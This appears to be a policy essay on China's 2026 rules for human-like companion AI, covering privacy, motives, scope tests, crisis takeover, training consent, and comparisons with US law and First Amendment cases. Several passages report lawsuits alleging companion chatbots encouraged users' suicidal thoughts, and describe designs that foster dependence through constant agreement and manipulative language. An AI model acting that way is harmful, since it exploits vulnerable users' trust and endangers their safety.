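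Two serious privacy objections to the draft are about parents and strangers, rather than the state, seeing a user's conversations. Parents would see part of the record through the alerts and summaries for guardians, and could have a child's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs imagined a 16-year-old whose only outlet for years had been a virtual companion, and a parent who decides the child is addicted and emails the company to erase everything. Singer and Sheehan relay the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that the human takeover could make matters worse if another person suddenly appears in a conversation about suicide that the user believed was private.

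The state's access depends on less conspicuous provisions. Article 9 requires companies to retain network logs, and Article 28 requires them to cooperate with inspections. Article 14 restricts the sharing of conversations except where the law provides otherwise. Article 23 requires companies to report a "major safety hazard" involving a user, but the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so the hazard need not be a danger to the user.

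Suppose a man tells his AI companion late one night that officials have demolished his house, and that he is furious enough to go to Beijing and protest. Article 11 would require the company to recognise his fury. Whether Article 23 would then require it to report him depends on what counts as a hazard, and the draft neither includes nor excludes political anger. The authorities could easily identify him, since apps of this kind already verify users by phone or ID number, as Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains. The draft would add a company's assessment of his state of mind.

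However, no article requires companies to routinely send emotional assessments to the government. The reports that go to provincial offices cover user numbers, age groups and the company's procedures. The draft also requires encryption and says in two places that companies must protect users' privacy when identifying or assessing them. It lets users delete their chats, although this right may not cover the logs kept under Article 9.

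Chinese companies also do not always hand over what officials want. ChinAI notes that Alibaba and Tencent refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. A duty to collect information therefore does not necessarily mean that the police will get it. But a company that can resist a standing demand for commercially valuable data may find it much harder to refuse an inspector who asks about one user.

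This kind of monitoring also exists outside China. New York requires companion services to detect suicidal thoughts. According to Just Security, OpenAI says it may notify a teenager's parents, and in rare cases the police, when its systems and trained reviewers identify acute distress. The Chinese draft goes further by requiring companies to assess every user's dependence. It would also apply in a country where people can get into trouble for their opinions and have little chance of challenging a report in court, so a safeguard that seems tolerable in California could be dangerous there, even if worded identically.

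Digital Doppelganger's *Beijing Is Watching Your Chatbot Girlfriend*, a newsletter post on the final rules, concedes in its opening lines that Beijing is not really watching, despite the headline. That seems right on the evidence so far. The draft would create sensitive records that the state could obtain, and it sets few limits on how the state could use them. But nobody has produced evidence that the CAC wanted the records in order to watch users, or a case in which officials used them against a user.

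### Marriage and the birth rate

The claim about marriage spread later and more widely. The New York Times article that The Star reprinted in March 2026 opens with Phoebe Zhang, a 21-year-old student who has never been on a date with a human and has two AI boyfriends, one of them a patriotic military commander. According to the article, the Party wants young women to marry and have children, and chatbot romance makes it harder to reverse the fall in population. Hong Shen, who studies AI users at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that the government's "obsession with low birthrates" may be contributing to a broader rethinking of AI.

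When the final rules took effect in July, Sheehan told the Wall Street Journal that officials disliked the idea of chatbots taking many people "out of the marriage market". Fox Business' *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens*, which reported the interview, put the birth rate in its headline. Sheehan also imagined a future in which 15 million Chinese women say their partner is a chatbot and have no children as a result. In August the Guardian listed "singledom" among the authorities' worries, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy*. By then Notebookcheck was presenting the concern about marriage and childbearing as policymakers' own, without citing any of them.

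The Guardian quotes official language about "emotional dependence or addiction" and services that "replace social interaction". The Times quotes the same ban on replacing social interaction. In these articles, only the journalists and analysts mention singledom, marriage and babies. The analysts may still be right, and Sheehan in particular knows Chinese AI policy well, but is making an informed guess about motives and cites no document.

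The draft's closest provisions to a family policy are Article 9, which bans making the replacement of social interaction a design goal, and Article 7, which bans services that damage users' relationships. Neither mentions marriage or births, and both cover friendships as much as marriages. Officials also gave other reasons in public. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's account of the day the rules took effect, cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. The experts it quotes worry about weaker social ties, and none mentions marriage. Sixth Tone reported that Zhang Linghan, a prominent legal scholar in Beijing, likewise spoke of psychological dependence and declining social skills.

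The rules also seem poorly suited to raising marriage or birth rates, because they don't stop adults from having AI partners. The draft would let adults use AI companions, subject to reminders and checks for dependence. The final rules, as Just Security describes them, ban virtual partners for minors, who are too young to marry anyway, but a 24-year-old woman may keep her AI boyfriend.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, since officials already anxious about the birth rate may well have found it easier to support limits on AI companions that were drafted for other reasons. This would explain why so many observers sense the concern and none can point to it in the text. But the threat to births may have been modest. Monthly downloads of Xingye and its ByteDance rival had fallen by about 95 percent from their peak, according to Sensor Tower figures in the Times article. Shen thought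 some users had moved to general-purpose chatbots. Shen also doubted that regulation would help, because women turn to AI out of loneliness and frustration with gender roles, which the rules do not change.

### How the two kinds of aim fit together

Chinese authors do not always separate protection from politics, though many readers who argued over the draft assumed it had to be mainly one or the other. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison of Chinese and American rules on artificial intimacy, Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and leaves adults to choose, stepping in only for extremes such as suicide, while the Chinese approach starts from the user's vulnerability and responds by building values into the AI's design. On this account, the socialist values are part of the protection. An official who accepts this argument would see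 no tension between Article 10 and Article 11, even if a liberal reader rejects it.

The two aims can also lead to the same rule. A person who depends on a chatbot is easier to influence. A psychologist would worry that the company will exploit this to sell subscriptions, and a propaganda official would worry about what else the chatbot might persuade the person to believe. Both would support a ban on emotional manipulation. Jan Krikke combined the two motives in Asia Times, writing that China would not let these systems "replace human bonds or destabilize social order".

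Where user protection and political control would call for the same rule, the draft's wording doesn't reveal which aim is behind it, so enforcement is better evidence. Penalties for designs that keep lonely users talking would suggest protection. If nearly all the penalties concern forbidden opinions, the dependence clauses would begin to look as if they were included mainly for show. The technical standards could also help, since they might limit "extreme emotions" to clinical signs of distress or include anger at the government. So could figures on how many users companies report under the hazard clause, and for what. The birth-rate reading would be much stronger if officials restricted romantic companions for adults in their twenties, or if an official speech linked AI companions to birth rates.

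The best test would be a case where protecting users conflicts with political control. Users of Chinese companion apps already get notices mid-chat that their message has been blocked, according to the Times article, and some chatbots change the subject when a topic is off limits. A user might write of wanting to die because a relative was imprisoned for political activity. A company that put the user's safety first would send a comforting reply and bring in a human operator. If the company instead blocked the message because it mentioned a political prisoner, no operator would step in.

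## The consultation in January 2026: official reasons and objections from lawyers

The CAC left most of the explaining to outside experts, whose commentaries it published alongside the draft. One of these experts, Li Qiangzhi, is deputy director of the policy and economics institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy. Li is therefore hardly a neutral judge of a government draft, but gave far more detailed reasons for it than the CAC did in its brief notice.

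The public objections come mostly from lawyers and policy analysts who published their comments themselves, some within days and some after the consultation had closed. They doubted that a company could do what the draft required, though none of them disputed that companion chatbots can do harm.

### Li Qiangzhi's case for the draft

According to Geopolitechs, Li said the rules aimed to uphold human dignity (in Li's phrase, to "safeguard digital personas"), guard against addiction and dependence, and protect life and health. Li also warned that companion services could misuse or leak users' most intimate thoughts, and that their human-like design can foster irrational attachment and lead users to withdraw from other people. Weak age checks and content filters, Li added, can endanger vulnerable users' mental health and even their physical safety.

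Privacy is listed first among these risks but is missing from the aims, unless Li meant dignity to include it. Li also put content safety first in a general list of the industry's problems, which is hard to reconcile with Winston Ma's idea that the regulator had moved on from content safety.

Li's examples came from abroad. Character.AI faced American lawsuits over claims that its chatbots had induced suicidal behaviour in teenagers, and Italy had acted against Replika, partly over its weak age checks. Li added that few other areas of AI had drawn the attention of lawmakers, regulators and courts at the same time, and cited the New York and California laws, investigations by the US Federal Trade Commission, and strict obligations for emotional companions under the EU's AI Act. Li overstated the EU rules. As Geopolitechs explains in the same article, the Act does not automatically class consumer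 companions as high-risk. The strict duties apply when a system is used in a sensitive area such as education or healthcare, although the European Commission could add companions to the high-risk list later.

There was less evidence of harm in China. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an article by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, mentions a teenager in China who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under the influence of its suggestive conversation. The article gives no name, date or product. 贾 and 龙, the Han Kun lawyers, thought extreme incidents reported in the media had hastened the rules, but they didn't identify any either. Chinese users may well have been harmed, but the public case for the draft relied on American and Italian examples.

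Li also presented companion AI as something the state wanted more of. Citing the State Council's "AI+" plan, Li hoped companion AI would help build a "warmer" intelligent society. Li said technical advances had taken these services from mechanical dialogue to deep empathy. This conflicts with the other half of Li's argument, since the empathy that Li praised is also what makes some people dependent. But the state's support for the industry gave commercial objections a chance of success, because a regulator whose superiors want an industry to grow can't easily ignore a complaint that one of its clauses would severely damage that industry.

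### Which chatbots interact emotionally

Almost every duty in the draft depends on whether a service engages in "emotional interaction", a term the draft does not define. 贾 and 龙 asked whether a chatbot that only answers factual questions or explains science would be exempt. According to Geopolitechs, the term was closer to a description than a legal concept. A virtual boyfriend obviously qualifies, but an agent that helps someone practise spoken English might, depending on its purpose, its design and how deep the relationship with the user becomes.

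Law firms advising foreign clients also disagreed about which systems the draft covered. William Fry thought the CAC was separating emotionally interactive systems from general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) listed personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots alongside AI companions. The maker of a general assistant would have started on a security assessment if it followed Mayer Brown, but might have done nothing if it followed William Fry.

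New York and California had avoided part of this problem by exempting whole kinds of product, such as customer service bots and, according to Asia Times, video game characters. General chatbots have by far the most users, but Singer and Sheehan found both laws ambiguous about those that people use for company.

Singer and Sheehan suggested that the CAC might regulate a type of behaviour, whichever product displays it. They described a proposal along these lines by Hong Yanqing, an influential legal scholar who belongs to TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, and often helps to draft its standards. Hong's test has three criteria:

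1. The system can recognise emotions, and this capability is active.
2. The results affect what the model says.
3. The model has a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue that meets any two of these counts as emotional interaction. The third criterion presumably refers to a designed, consistent pattern of sympathetic replies, as opposed to an occasional kind word. Applied to some familiar products, the test gives these results:

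| Product | Recognises emotion | Changes its replies | Empathetic style | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app that tracks the user's mood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companion app with a loving character but no mood tracking | No | No | Yes | No |
| General assistant comforting a user | Arguably | Arguably | Perhaps | Unclear |
| Customer service bot that detects anger and softens its tone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
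| Customer service bot that apologises to everyone | No | No | At most | No |

The test gives a clearly sensible result only for the companion app that tracks moods. Suppose a man asking a general assistant for help with a spreadsheet mentions that his mother died last week, and the assistant replies gently. A language model can do this just by processing the sentence, without a separate component for detecting grief. If that counts as active emotion recognition, the assistant meets the first two criteria, as does nearly any modern chatbot that responds sensibly to a feeling. If only a dedicated detector counts, the test excludes the assistant, but it also excludes a romantic companion built without one. The test also covers a customer service bot that can tell when people are angry, although users are unlikely to grow attached to it.

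One problem is that the criteria overlap. A system cannot act on an emotion it has not recognised, so any system that meets the second criterion also meets the first. Every way of passing the test therefore includes emotion recognition, and a company could stay outside the rules by switching it off. This is a bad incentive, because under Article 11 of the draft companies are supposed to notice when users are in distress. A developer who added a detector for suicidal messages to an ordinary assistant, and had it bring up a helpline number, would meet the first two criteria and might take on the whole set of duties. Hong may have an answer, since Singer and Sheehan report that the proposal discusses its pitfalls in detail.

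The test also classifies individual dialogues, while much of the draft regulates whole services. It makes sense to apply the suicide provisions from the moment a chat turns emotional, but it is harder to see how a company would file a security assessment for only an assistant's emotional conversations.

The final rules excluded customer service, question answering and work assistants that involve no sustained emotional interaction, according to HKCNA's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Even so, 董慧娟 and 汪彬 thought the core concepts needed work and recommended a general definition followed by a list of examples.

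贾 and 龙 found other loose terms in the draft. A company can count its users, but it may struggle to judge whether a new technology has caused a "major change" in its service, or whether the service might affect national security. Either would trigger a security assessment, without exemptions. The two lawyers also wondered how a company whose characters send pictures would decide whether a colour or object in them had a hidden, forbidden meaning. They pointed out that the draft referred providers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for filing their algorithms, but those rules require filing only from services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. A private chat between one user and one invented character doesn't obviously do either.

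### Training on users' conversations

The scope of the rules mattered to companies mainly because of Article 15, which would let them train models on users' conversations only with separate consent. According to Geopolitechs, the existing practice of using conversations unless users opt out follows the national standards on generative AI safety. The draft would forbid this practice for any service that counted as anthropomorphic.

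SESEC, a European standards office in China, described the clause as a prohibition and left out the exception for consent. Geopolitechs thought the exception would make little difference in practice, since such data would become "almost impossible to obtain". Presumably this is because most people never change a default setting, so few would consent if the default were no. Users also gain little by agreeing, and on a companion app the request concerns things they may have told nobody else.

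Companies want this data because good training material is scarce and because users' reactions are among the most valuable signals for fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. If thousands of people rephrase a question after the same kind of answer, the developer learns that the answer was poor, which it could not learn from books or websites. Geopolitechs expected the clause to affect how quickly companies could improve their models and how well their products could compete. Singer and Sheehan called it a "major blow" and thought the CAC might well soften or remove it.

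Neither gave an estimate of the cost or of how many users would refuse, so "almost impossible" is a guess, though a reasonable one. The clause is also more defensible than its critics allowed. A woman who tells an AI companion about an affair has not obviously agreed to let a company train its next model on the story, even if there was a notice in a settings menu she never opened. The clause may also affect users' dependence on chatbots. A companion model fine-tuned on whatever kept earlier users talking will probably get better at keeping people talking, and requiring consent would slow that process, whether or not the drafters intended this.

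Much of the disagreement disappears if the rules cover only companion apps. They would then burden only the companies that handle the most sensitive conversations, for which strict rules are easy to defend. If the rules cover every assistant that can console someone, they would burden most of the consumer AI industry. Singer and Sheehan therefore doubted that the CAC would choose the wider scope. Officials presumably knew that such a rule would hurt China's competitiveness, and they had spent three years making compliance simpler.

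### A teenager's chat history

The Personal Information Protection Law requires a guardian's consent for processing a child's personal information only when the child is under 14, so a 15-year-old can consent alone. As 贾 and 龙 noted, the draft instead gives guardians powers over all users under 18.

One of these powers is to have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs asked what a company should do if a guardian demands the deletion of a 15-year-old's conversations with a virtual companion and the teenager firmly objects. The draft provides no answer. Article 14 gives nobody a right to keep a chat history, and the guardian need not give a reason. Article 12 requires an appeals channel only for users whom the system has switched to minor mode. A cautious company would probably side with the parent, because it needs the parent's consent to offer the teenager a companion.

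Geopolitechs also suggested that a company collecting a 16-year-old's data in minor mode would need separate consent from both the teenager and the guardian, which goes somewhat beyond the text. Article 12 requires the guardian's explicit consent to the companionship service, but Article 14 requires the guardian's separate consent only before the company gives minor-mode data to a third party. The teenager and the guardian would still both have a say over the same data, but less often than Geopolitechs suggested.

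Parents can have good reasons to want a chat history deleted. A mother who finds months of sexual role-play on her son's phone may not want the company to keep it. But deletion seems a weak remedy for addiction, since the boy can start a new chat the same evening. Article 12 of the draft gives parents better tools for that, including limits on hours and the power to block a character. Deletion removes the record and, in an app that builds a character's memory from past chats, the character as the teenager knew it. This could be a real bereavement for a teenager who has confided in that character for years.

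Deletion could also destroy evidence. If a girl had told her AI companion that her father was hitting her, the father could ask the company to erase the conversation. Some trace might survive in the network logs that Article 9 requires companies to keep, but the draft does not specify what those logs must contain.

The drafters could have limited the power to parents of children under 14, in line with the data protection law, or required the company to hear from the teenager first. Either change would have left companies with fewer family disputes to settle. Geopolitechs expected this part of the draft to be especially hard on start-ups making emotional companions or AI toys.

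### A stranger in the conversation

Singer and Sheehan described the human takeover as "striking and logistically complicated". They understood the instinct behind it but shared Jeremy Daum's worry about a stranger appearing in a private conversation.

The draft does not say whether an employee who takes over from a companion chatbot when a user says she is going to kill herself should admit to being a person. If the employee does, a user who has confided in the chatbot for months learns that strangers can read what she wrote, at the moment when she is least able to bear it. If the employee carries on in the character's voice, the company is deceiving her, and the notice required by Article 16, which tells her that she is talking to an AI, becomes false. The draft also sets no training requirement or response time for operators, and no limit on how much of the earlier conversation they may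 read.

Daum's warning is a conjecture about how people would react, and Singer and Sheehan cite no study that tested it. Crisis lines work on the assumption that talking to a trained person helps, but their callers have chosen to talk to a person, while some users may have turned to a chatbot because they could not face doing so. Over time, as users learn which words bring in a stranger, some will also stop typing those words, and the company will lose its clearest sign that they are in trouble.

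A human can take over only once the system has recognised the crisis. Zhao Wenya, a lawyer at Beijing Ocean Law Firm, told Sixth Tone that the safety duties were "very strict" and that algorithms would need to become better at reading human language, for example to identify suicidal intent. This is especially difficult in role-playing apps, where users act out stories in which characters threaten to die. A user who does intend to die may only hint at it, for example by asking who would look after the cat.

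The draft requires human intervention in fewer cases than some readers thought. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026), an article for American readers, described human intervention "when suicide is mentioned", but Article 11 requires a human to take over only when the user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm. This avoids many false alarms but leaves a user who only hints at suicide with an automated reply.

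Providers would also need staff to take over these conversations, and Article 8 does not fix a ratio of moderators to users. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm in a given month, and that each takeover lasts an hour. An app of Xingye's size, with 4.6 million monthly users, would have about 150 takeovers a day, which would fill 19 eight-hour shifts. An assistant of Doubao's size, with 382 million users, would have nearly 13,000 a day and need about 1,600 shifts. A start-up with 20,000 users would have fewer than one a day but would still need somebody on call at all hours, which means at least four full-time employees. The duty would be manageable for a successful companion app, but it would be enormous for a general assistant and could put a small company out of business.

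The company must also try to reach the user's emergency contact, but only minors and older users have to name one, so the company may have nobody to call if a 30-year-old user is suicidal.

### What a technical standard could settle

Singer and Sheehan reported in late February, a month after the consultation closed, that TC260 had already called for submissions for a standard to accompany the rules. They expected defining emotional interaction to be one of the standard's main tasks. SESEC had also predicted national standards because a high-level document like the draft could not easily set numerical thresholds, but the CAC had not confirmed this prediction. SESEC's own summary of the draft says that services would continuously display a label to the effect that the AI has no human emotions or consciousness, but the draft does not contain that wording.

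An expert commentary that the CAC published after the final rules came out shows what officials might hope to get from such a standard. It listed reminders among the provisions suited to a standard, since a committee can specify the size, colour, position and frequency of a pop-up. According to the commentary, the industry could also agree on how to measure how well a service recognises users in extreme situations, using accuracy rates and warning thresholds such as hours of continuous use or the density of negative words. A standard would work less well for the bans on harmful content and on pandering to users, it argued, because no list could cover every case and companies could easily get round one. To comply with these bans, a company would have to show that it had designed its whole service to avoid harm.

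Part of the commentary, an official essay on the dangers of human-like AI, is available in English because *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) examined government documents for signs of AI writing. The paper's detector flagged 79 percent of the commentary. Few outsiders have checked how well the detector works on Chinese, but the commentary may well have been written mostly by an AI, which is a reason not to treat every phrase in it as a considered statement of policy.

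A standard could greatly improve the human takeover by setting response times, training for operators and a script for their first message. It could also adopt Hong's test or a better one. But it could hardly restore the opt-out for training data if a higher-ranking rule required separate consent, and a cybersecurity committee is not the right body to decide whether a 15-year-old's wishes should outweigh a parent's. Singer and Sheehan also saw a risk that relying on standards could leave China with both vague regulations and overly prescriptive compliance demands.

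The regulation on AI labels and its supporting standard had taken effect on the same day, but the rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026 without one. At the time, Xinhua carried comments from Fan Kefeng, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who listed drafting supporting standards among the next steps. TC260 does not appear to have published one for these services by early December.

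On 26 November, Ma Yufei (2026), in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接*, a commentary for the newspaper Legal Daily, was still asking how to turn duties such as helping users in extreme situations, or not pandering to them, into requirements a company could test. Ma Yufei thought that checking single replies would not be enough, because a companion's influence comes from its designed personality, from responses whose timing and tone fit the user's mood, and from a memory that builds up a record of the user's weak points over months. A standard would therefore have to measure how the relationship develops. It would also have to specify who is responsible, since one company may train the underlying model, another adapt it, a third run the service and a fourth sell the device.

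## January and February 2026: what American analysts found worth copying

Some analysts in the United States asked whether American lawmakers should borrow from China's draft. Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, made the fullest argument for doing so in an essay in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 26 January 2026, the day after the consultation closed. Sofi wanted lawmakers to adopt several of the draft's mechanisms without the political rules around them. On 26 February, Singer and Sheehan compared how China and California would enforce their rules, and suggested learning from both.

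### Attachment as a sign of success

Sofi begins by arguing that companies tune companion chatbots to keep people talking and judge them by whether users come back. By that measure, someone who chats for three hours in the middle of the night counts as a success, and so does a lonely teenager who grows attached to a character because it remembers personal details and simulates sympathy. Engineers would not see a problem in the usage figures for either user.

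The danger appears when that teenager is in crisis. According to Sofi, American services look for messages that resemble talk of self-harm and answer with a prepared reply that links to 988, the national crisis line. A determined user can get around the filter by choosing other words. Even when the filter works, one hotline link can hardly make up for the months the companion may have spent agreeing with the user and affirming every feeling. A therapist would tell the client not to act on harmful impulses and would challenge distorted thoughts.

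MiniMax's dependence on advertising partly supports this argument from incentives. But incentives don't show how many users are harmed, and Sofi relied mainly on one American company for evidence of harm.

### Sewell Setzer and the ban on minors

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes his mental breakdown as closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. Singer and Sheehan summarise her claim as being that the character subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

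Character.AI improved its detection of self-harm and its referrals to crisis services. According to Sofi, it also banned users under 18 in October 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google settled with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

Sofi writes that Setzer's death showed that the company had no systematic way to notice when simulated intimacy was becoming harmful. The case ended before trial, so no court made that finding. Sofi also refers to the company's "post-settlement safety changes", although the essay elsewhere dates them before the settlement. This error has little effect on the argument, because the lawsuits were already under way and could have prompted the changes.

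More importantly, Sofi claims that the ban on minors worked as "liability management" and left the product unchanged for adults, who can be just as vulnerable. Later lawsuits over a different chatbot, ChatGPT, support the point about adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the motion that led a San Francisco court to handle a dozen suits against OpenAI together. Five of the eight cases discussed in the motion are wrongful death claims, and the people who died were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The motion gives only one side's account of what ChatGPT did, but three of the five were adults, so a ban on minors would have made no difference to them.

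### The three mechanisms

Sofi credited the draft with three measures "that no US proposal appears to have attempted": the two-hour reminder, human intervention in a crisis, and limits on training with emotional conversations. All three would change how a companion chatbot works, whereas a label only informs the user.

The reminder is easy to build because it needs only a timer, not an analysis of what users write. Sofi calls it a "circuit breaker" and thinks it attacks the industry's main way of making money. This seems too strong, because the draft's pop-up leaves the conversation open. Users of MiniMax's companion apps also average little more than 70 minutes a day, so a typical user would rarely see a prompt that appears after two continuous hours. Those who did see it would be the heaviest users, who may need it most, but Sofi offers no evidence on whether they would stop.

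Sofi praised the draft's provision for human intervention because it treats companies as having a duty of care as well as a duty to disclose. Sofi also warned that phrases such as "I'm dying of embarrassment" could cause false alarms, but overlooked that the draft largely avoids them by having a human take over only when users explicitly propose suicide or self-harm.

That limit also makes the draft less of an improvement on American practice. Users who only hint at suicide get a prepared message, much like the canned reply Sofi criticised. A teenager who can word her distress to get past an American filter could probably get past a Chinese one too.

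A human takeover also comes too late to correct months of uncritical agreement. Article 9 of the draft deals with that problem more directly by forbidding companies to make dependence a design goal. Sofi's essay is about engagement, so it is odd that it doesn't discuss this ban, the provision closest to its complaint. The ban would be hard to enforce, however, because a company could say it had only aimed to make characters people liked.

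Sofi's name for the training rule, "data quarantine", is also a little misleading, because a company could use the conversations if it had the user's separate consent. Sofi's reason for the rule is good, though. People tell a confidant things they would otherwise tell a doctor, and Sofi thinks the records deserve protection comparable to health records.

### What American lawmakers had already tried

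The claim that no American proposal had attempted these measures is wrong about break reminders. California's SB 243, which Sofi mentions, already required them for known minors, and an early version of the bill would have required a timed notice for all users.

A New York bill, S 5668, went much further than a reminder. According to the free-speech organisation FIRE, it would shut down certain companion bots for 24 hours whenever they detected possible self-harm. But a stronger interruption isn't always safer. A man whose only confidant was a chatbot would lose access to it for a day just after telling it that he wanted to die. The company would still have to refer him to a crisis service, but he might not call.

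Sofi's claim is more accurate for the other two measures. Neither the New York nor the California law requires an employee to take over a suicidal user's conversation, or requires separate consent before companies train models on companion chats.

The essay is wrong about SB 1047, another California bill. Sofi lists it beside SB 243 as requiring companion chatbots to have safety protocols for minors. SB 1047 concerned catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, such as help with making weapons that could kill many people, rather than companion chatbots. It also never took effect, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, as Sofi acknowledges in the same sentence.

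These errors weaken the essay's claim about novelty more than its criticism of American law. Sofi argues that the American rules rest on an unstated theory that the market will solve the remaining problems if users know they are talking to a machine and minors are kept out. The New York and California laws do rely heavily on disclosure. The theory would be reasonable for software that people can easily stop using, but less so for products that companies design to be hard to stop using.

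### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Sofi didn't want the United States to copy the draft wholesale. Its political content rules would probably be unconstitutional there, and even rules written purely for safety could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Sofi's example is a rule requiring a chatbot to stop giving empathetic replies once it detects distress. A court might see this as the government favouring one viewpoint. A rule about a product's safety features would be more likely to survive in court, but Sofi thought the line between the two kinds of rule was unclear.

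Garcia's lawsuit came close to clarifying it. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot produced, and that the precedents protecting books, films and video games should protect it too, as Dobson Santiago recounts in *The Listener's First Amendment*. Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She therefore allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to go ahead, treating the app as a product for that purpose. The parties then settled, and no appeal court reviewed the decision.

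A Georgia judge had meanwhile applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT, which had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. OpenAI won that case in May 2025. The judge used a test that the First Amendment requires when public figures sue, treating the output as if it were a publisher's speech, but didn't decide whether it was. That question is still before the courts. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a federal case in which a woman says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband.

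There are good reasons to give chatbot output some protection as speech. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that without it a government could bar chatbots from recognising more than two genders. Lyons (2026) concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many outputs are protected speech.

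Dobson Santiago reaches a similar conclusion without giving the machine any rights. The Supreme Court struck down a law that restricted the delivery of foreign communist propaganda because Americans had a right to receive it, even though the foreign governments that sent it had doubtful rights of their own. On this view, a chatbot's user can likewise have a right to its output. The state could still regulate how a company builds a chatbot, for example by requiring age checks, because such a rule doesn't punish an idea.

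Companion chatbots are the hardest case for that distinction, as Dobson Santiago admits. If a company builds an app to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, the defect is what the app says to him. A rule against sending "Please don't go yet" whenever a user tries to leave would regulate both the app's design and its speech. A two-hour timer avoids most of this problem, although a notice that the state makes a company display is also a kind of compelled speech.

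Two months after Sofi's essay, the Supreme Court made rules about supportive talk harder to defend. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, a counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The court ruled 8–1 that the ban, as applied to talk, must pass strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Calling the talk a treatment did not exempt the ban from this test. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes how companies soon made similar free-speech arguments against other laws. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed the disputed provisions in May, before a court ruled on them.

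*Chiles* concerned a human counsellor, and the majority called its ruling narrow. But if courts come to treat chatbot output as protected speech, the decision will matter for crisis rules. A law that lets a chatbot discourage suicide but not encourage it favours one viewpoint, even if it is sensible. The state would then have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing suicide is surely a compelling interest, so courts might uphold a narrow ban, but they would probably strike down a general order for chatbots to be less sympathetic.

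Rulings on California's child-safety laws have been more favourable to regulation than the one Sofi cited. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that parts of the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code probably violated the First Amendment. In March 2026, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the same court narrowed the order blocking the code. It found too little reason to keep blocking the provision on estimating users' ages, but held that limits on using children's data and a ban on "dark patterns", or manipulative interface designs, were probably too vague.

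The Ninth Circuit had also upheld California's law against addictive social media feeds in September 2025. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, reads the decisions as a guide for legislators, but Johnson is a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the design code and so was not neutral. In August 2026 a California judge again refused to block the feeds law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge regarded a personalised feed for minors as a "mirror" of their own interests and not as speech. The comparison between feeds and companion chatbots is limited, because a feed selects posts that other people wrote, while a companion produces new sentences.

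### Sofi's American substitutes

Because of the constitutional problem, Sofi proposed three substitutes that might achieve some of the draft's aims. Sofi thought the constraint could even lead to better policy than China's "surveillance-intensive approach", if American regulators acted at all.

Under the first proposal, regulators would set a standard of care for what a company must do when it detects crisis language, without requiring it to track every user's emotions, which is the most intrusive part of Article 11. New York already requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and make referrals, so the proposal would add a standard for judging whether the response was good enough. But Sofi had just explained that detecting crisis language fails because people in distress often avoid the obvious words. A system could catch more of them by considering how a user's mood had changed over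 several weeks, but that would be emotional monitoring, so any such standard would mean either more surveillance or more missed cases.

The second proposal would make a company a fiduciary, with a legal duty to act in its users' interests, as a financial adviser must act in a client's. The duty would apply to services that build up personal information through long-running conversations. They could not sell that information to advertisers, or use it to train more manipulative models or to increase engagement at the expense of users' well-being. This proposal fits Sofi's diagnosis best of the three, because it covers adults and deals with the incentive to exploit attachment.

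Sofi says the proposal needs no new constitutional theory, which is probably too optimistic. Dobson Santiago points to *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the Supreme Court treated the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions as speech and struck down a state privacy law. The Ninth Circuit's objection to vague limits on data would also apply to a statute that simply banned uses "misaligned with user interests". Legislators would do better to name the forbidden uses, as Sofi's examples do.

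The third proposal is for companies to adopt break reminders and session limits voluntarily, perhaps in return for protection from lawsuits. Sofi thought clear guidance would be more efficient than waiting for families to sue each company in turn. But elsewhere the essay blames industry lobbying for steering American policy towards voluntary measures like this one. The exchange could also be a poor bargain for users, because a company can add a pop-up for almost nothing, while immunity could block a bereaved family's lawsuit. Whether it is fair depends on how well reminders work and which claims the company would be protected from.

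### The sale of Character.AI

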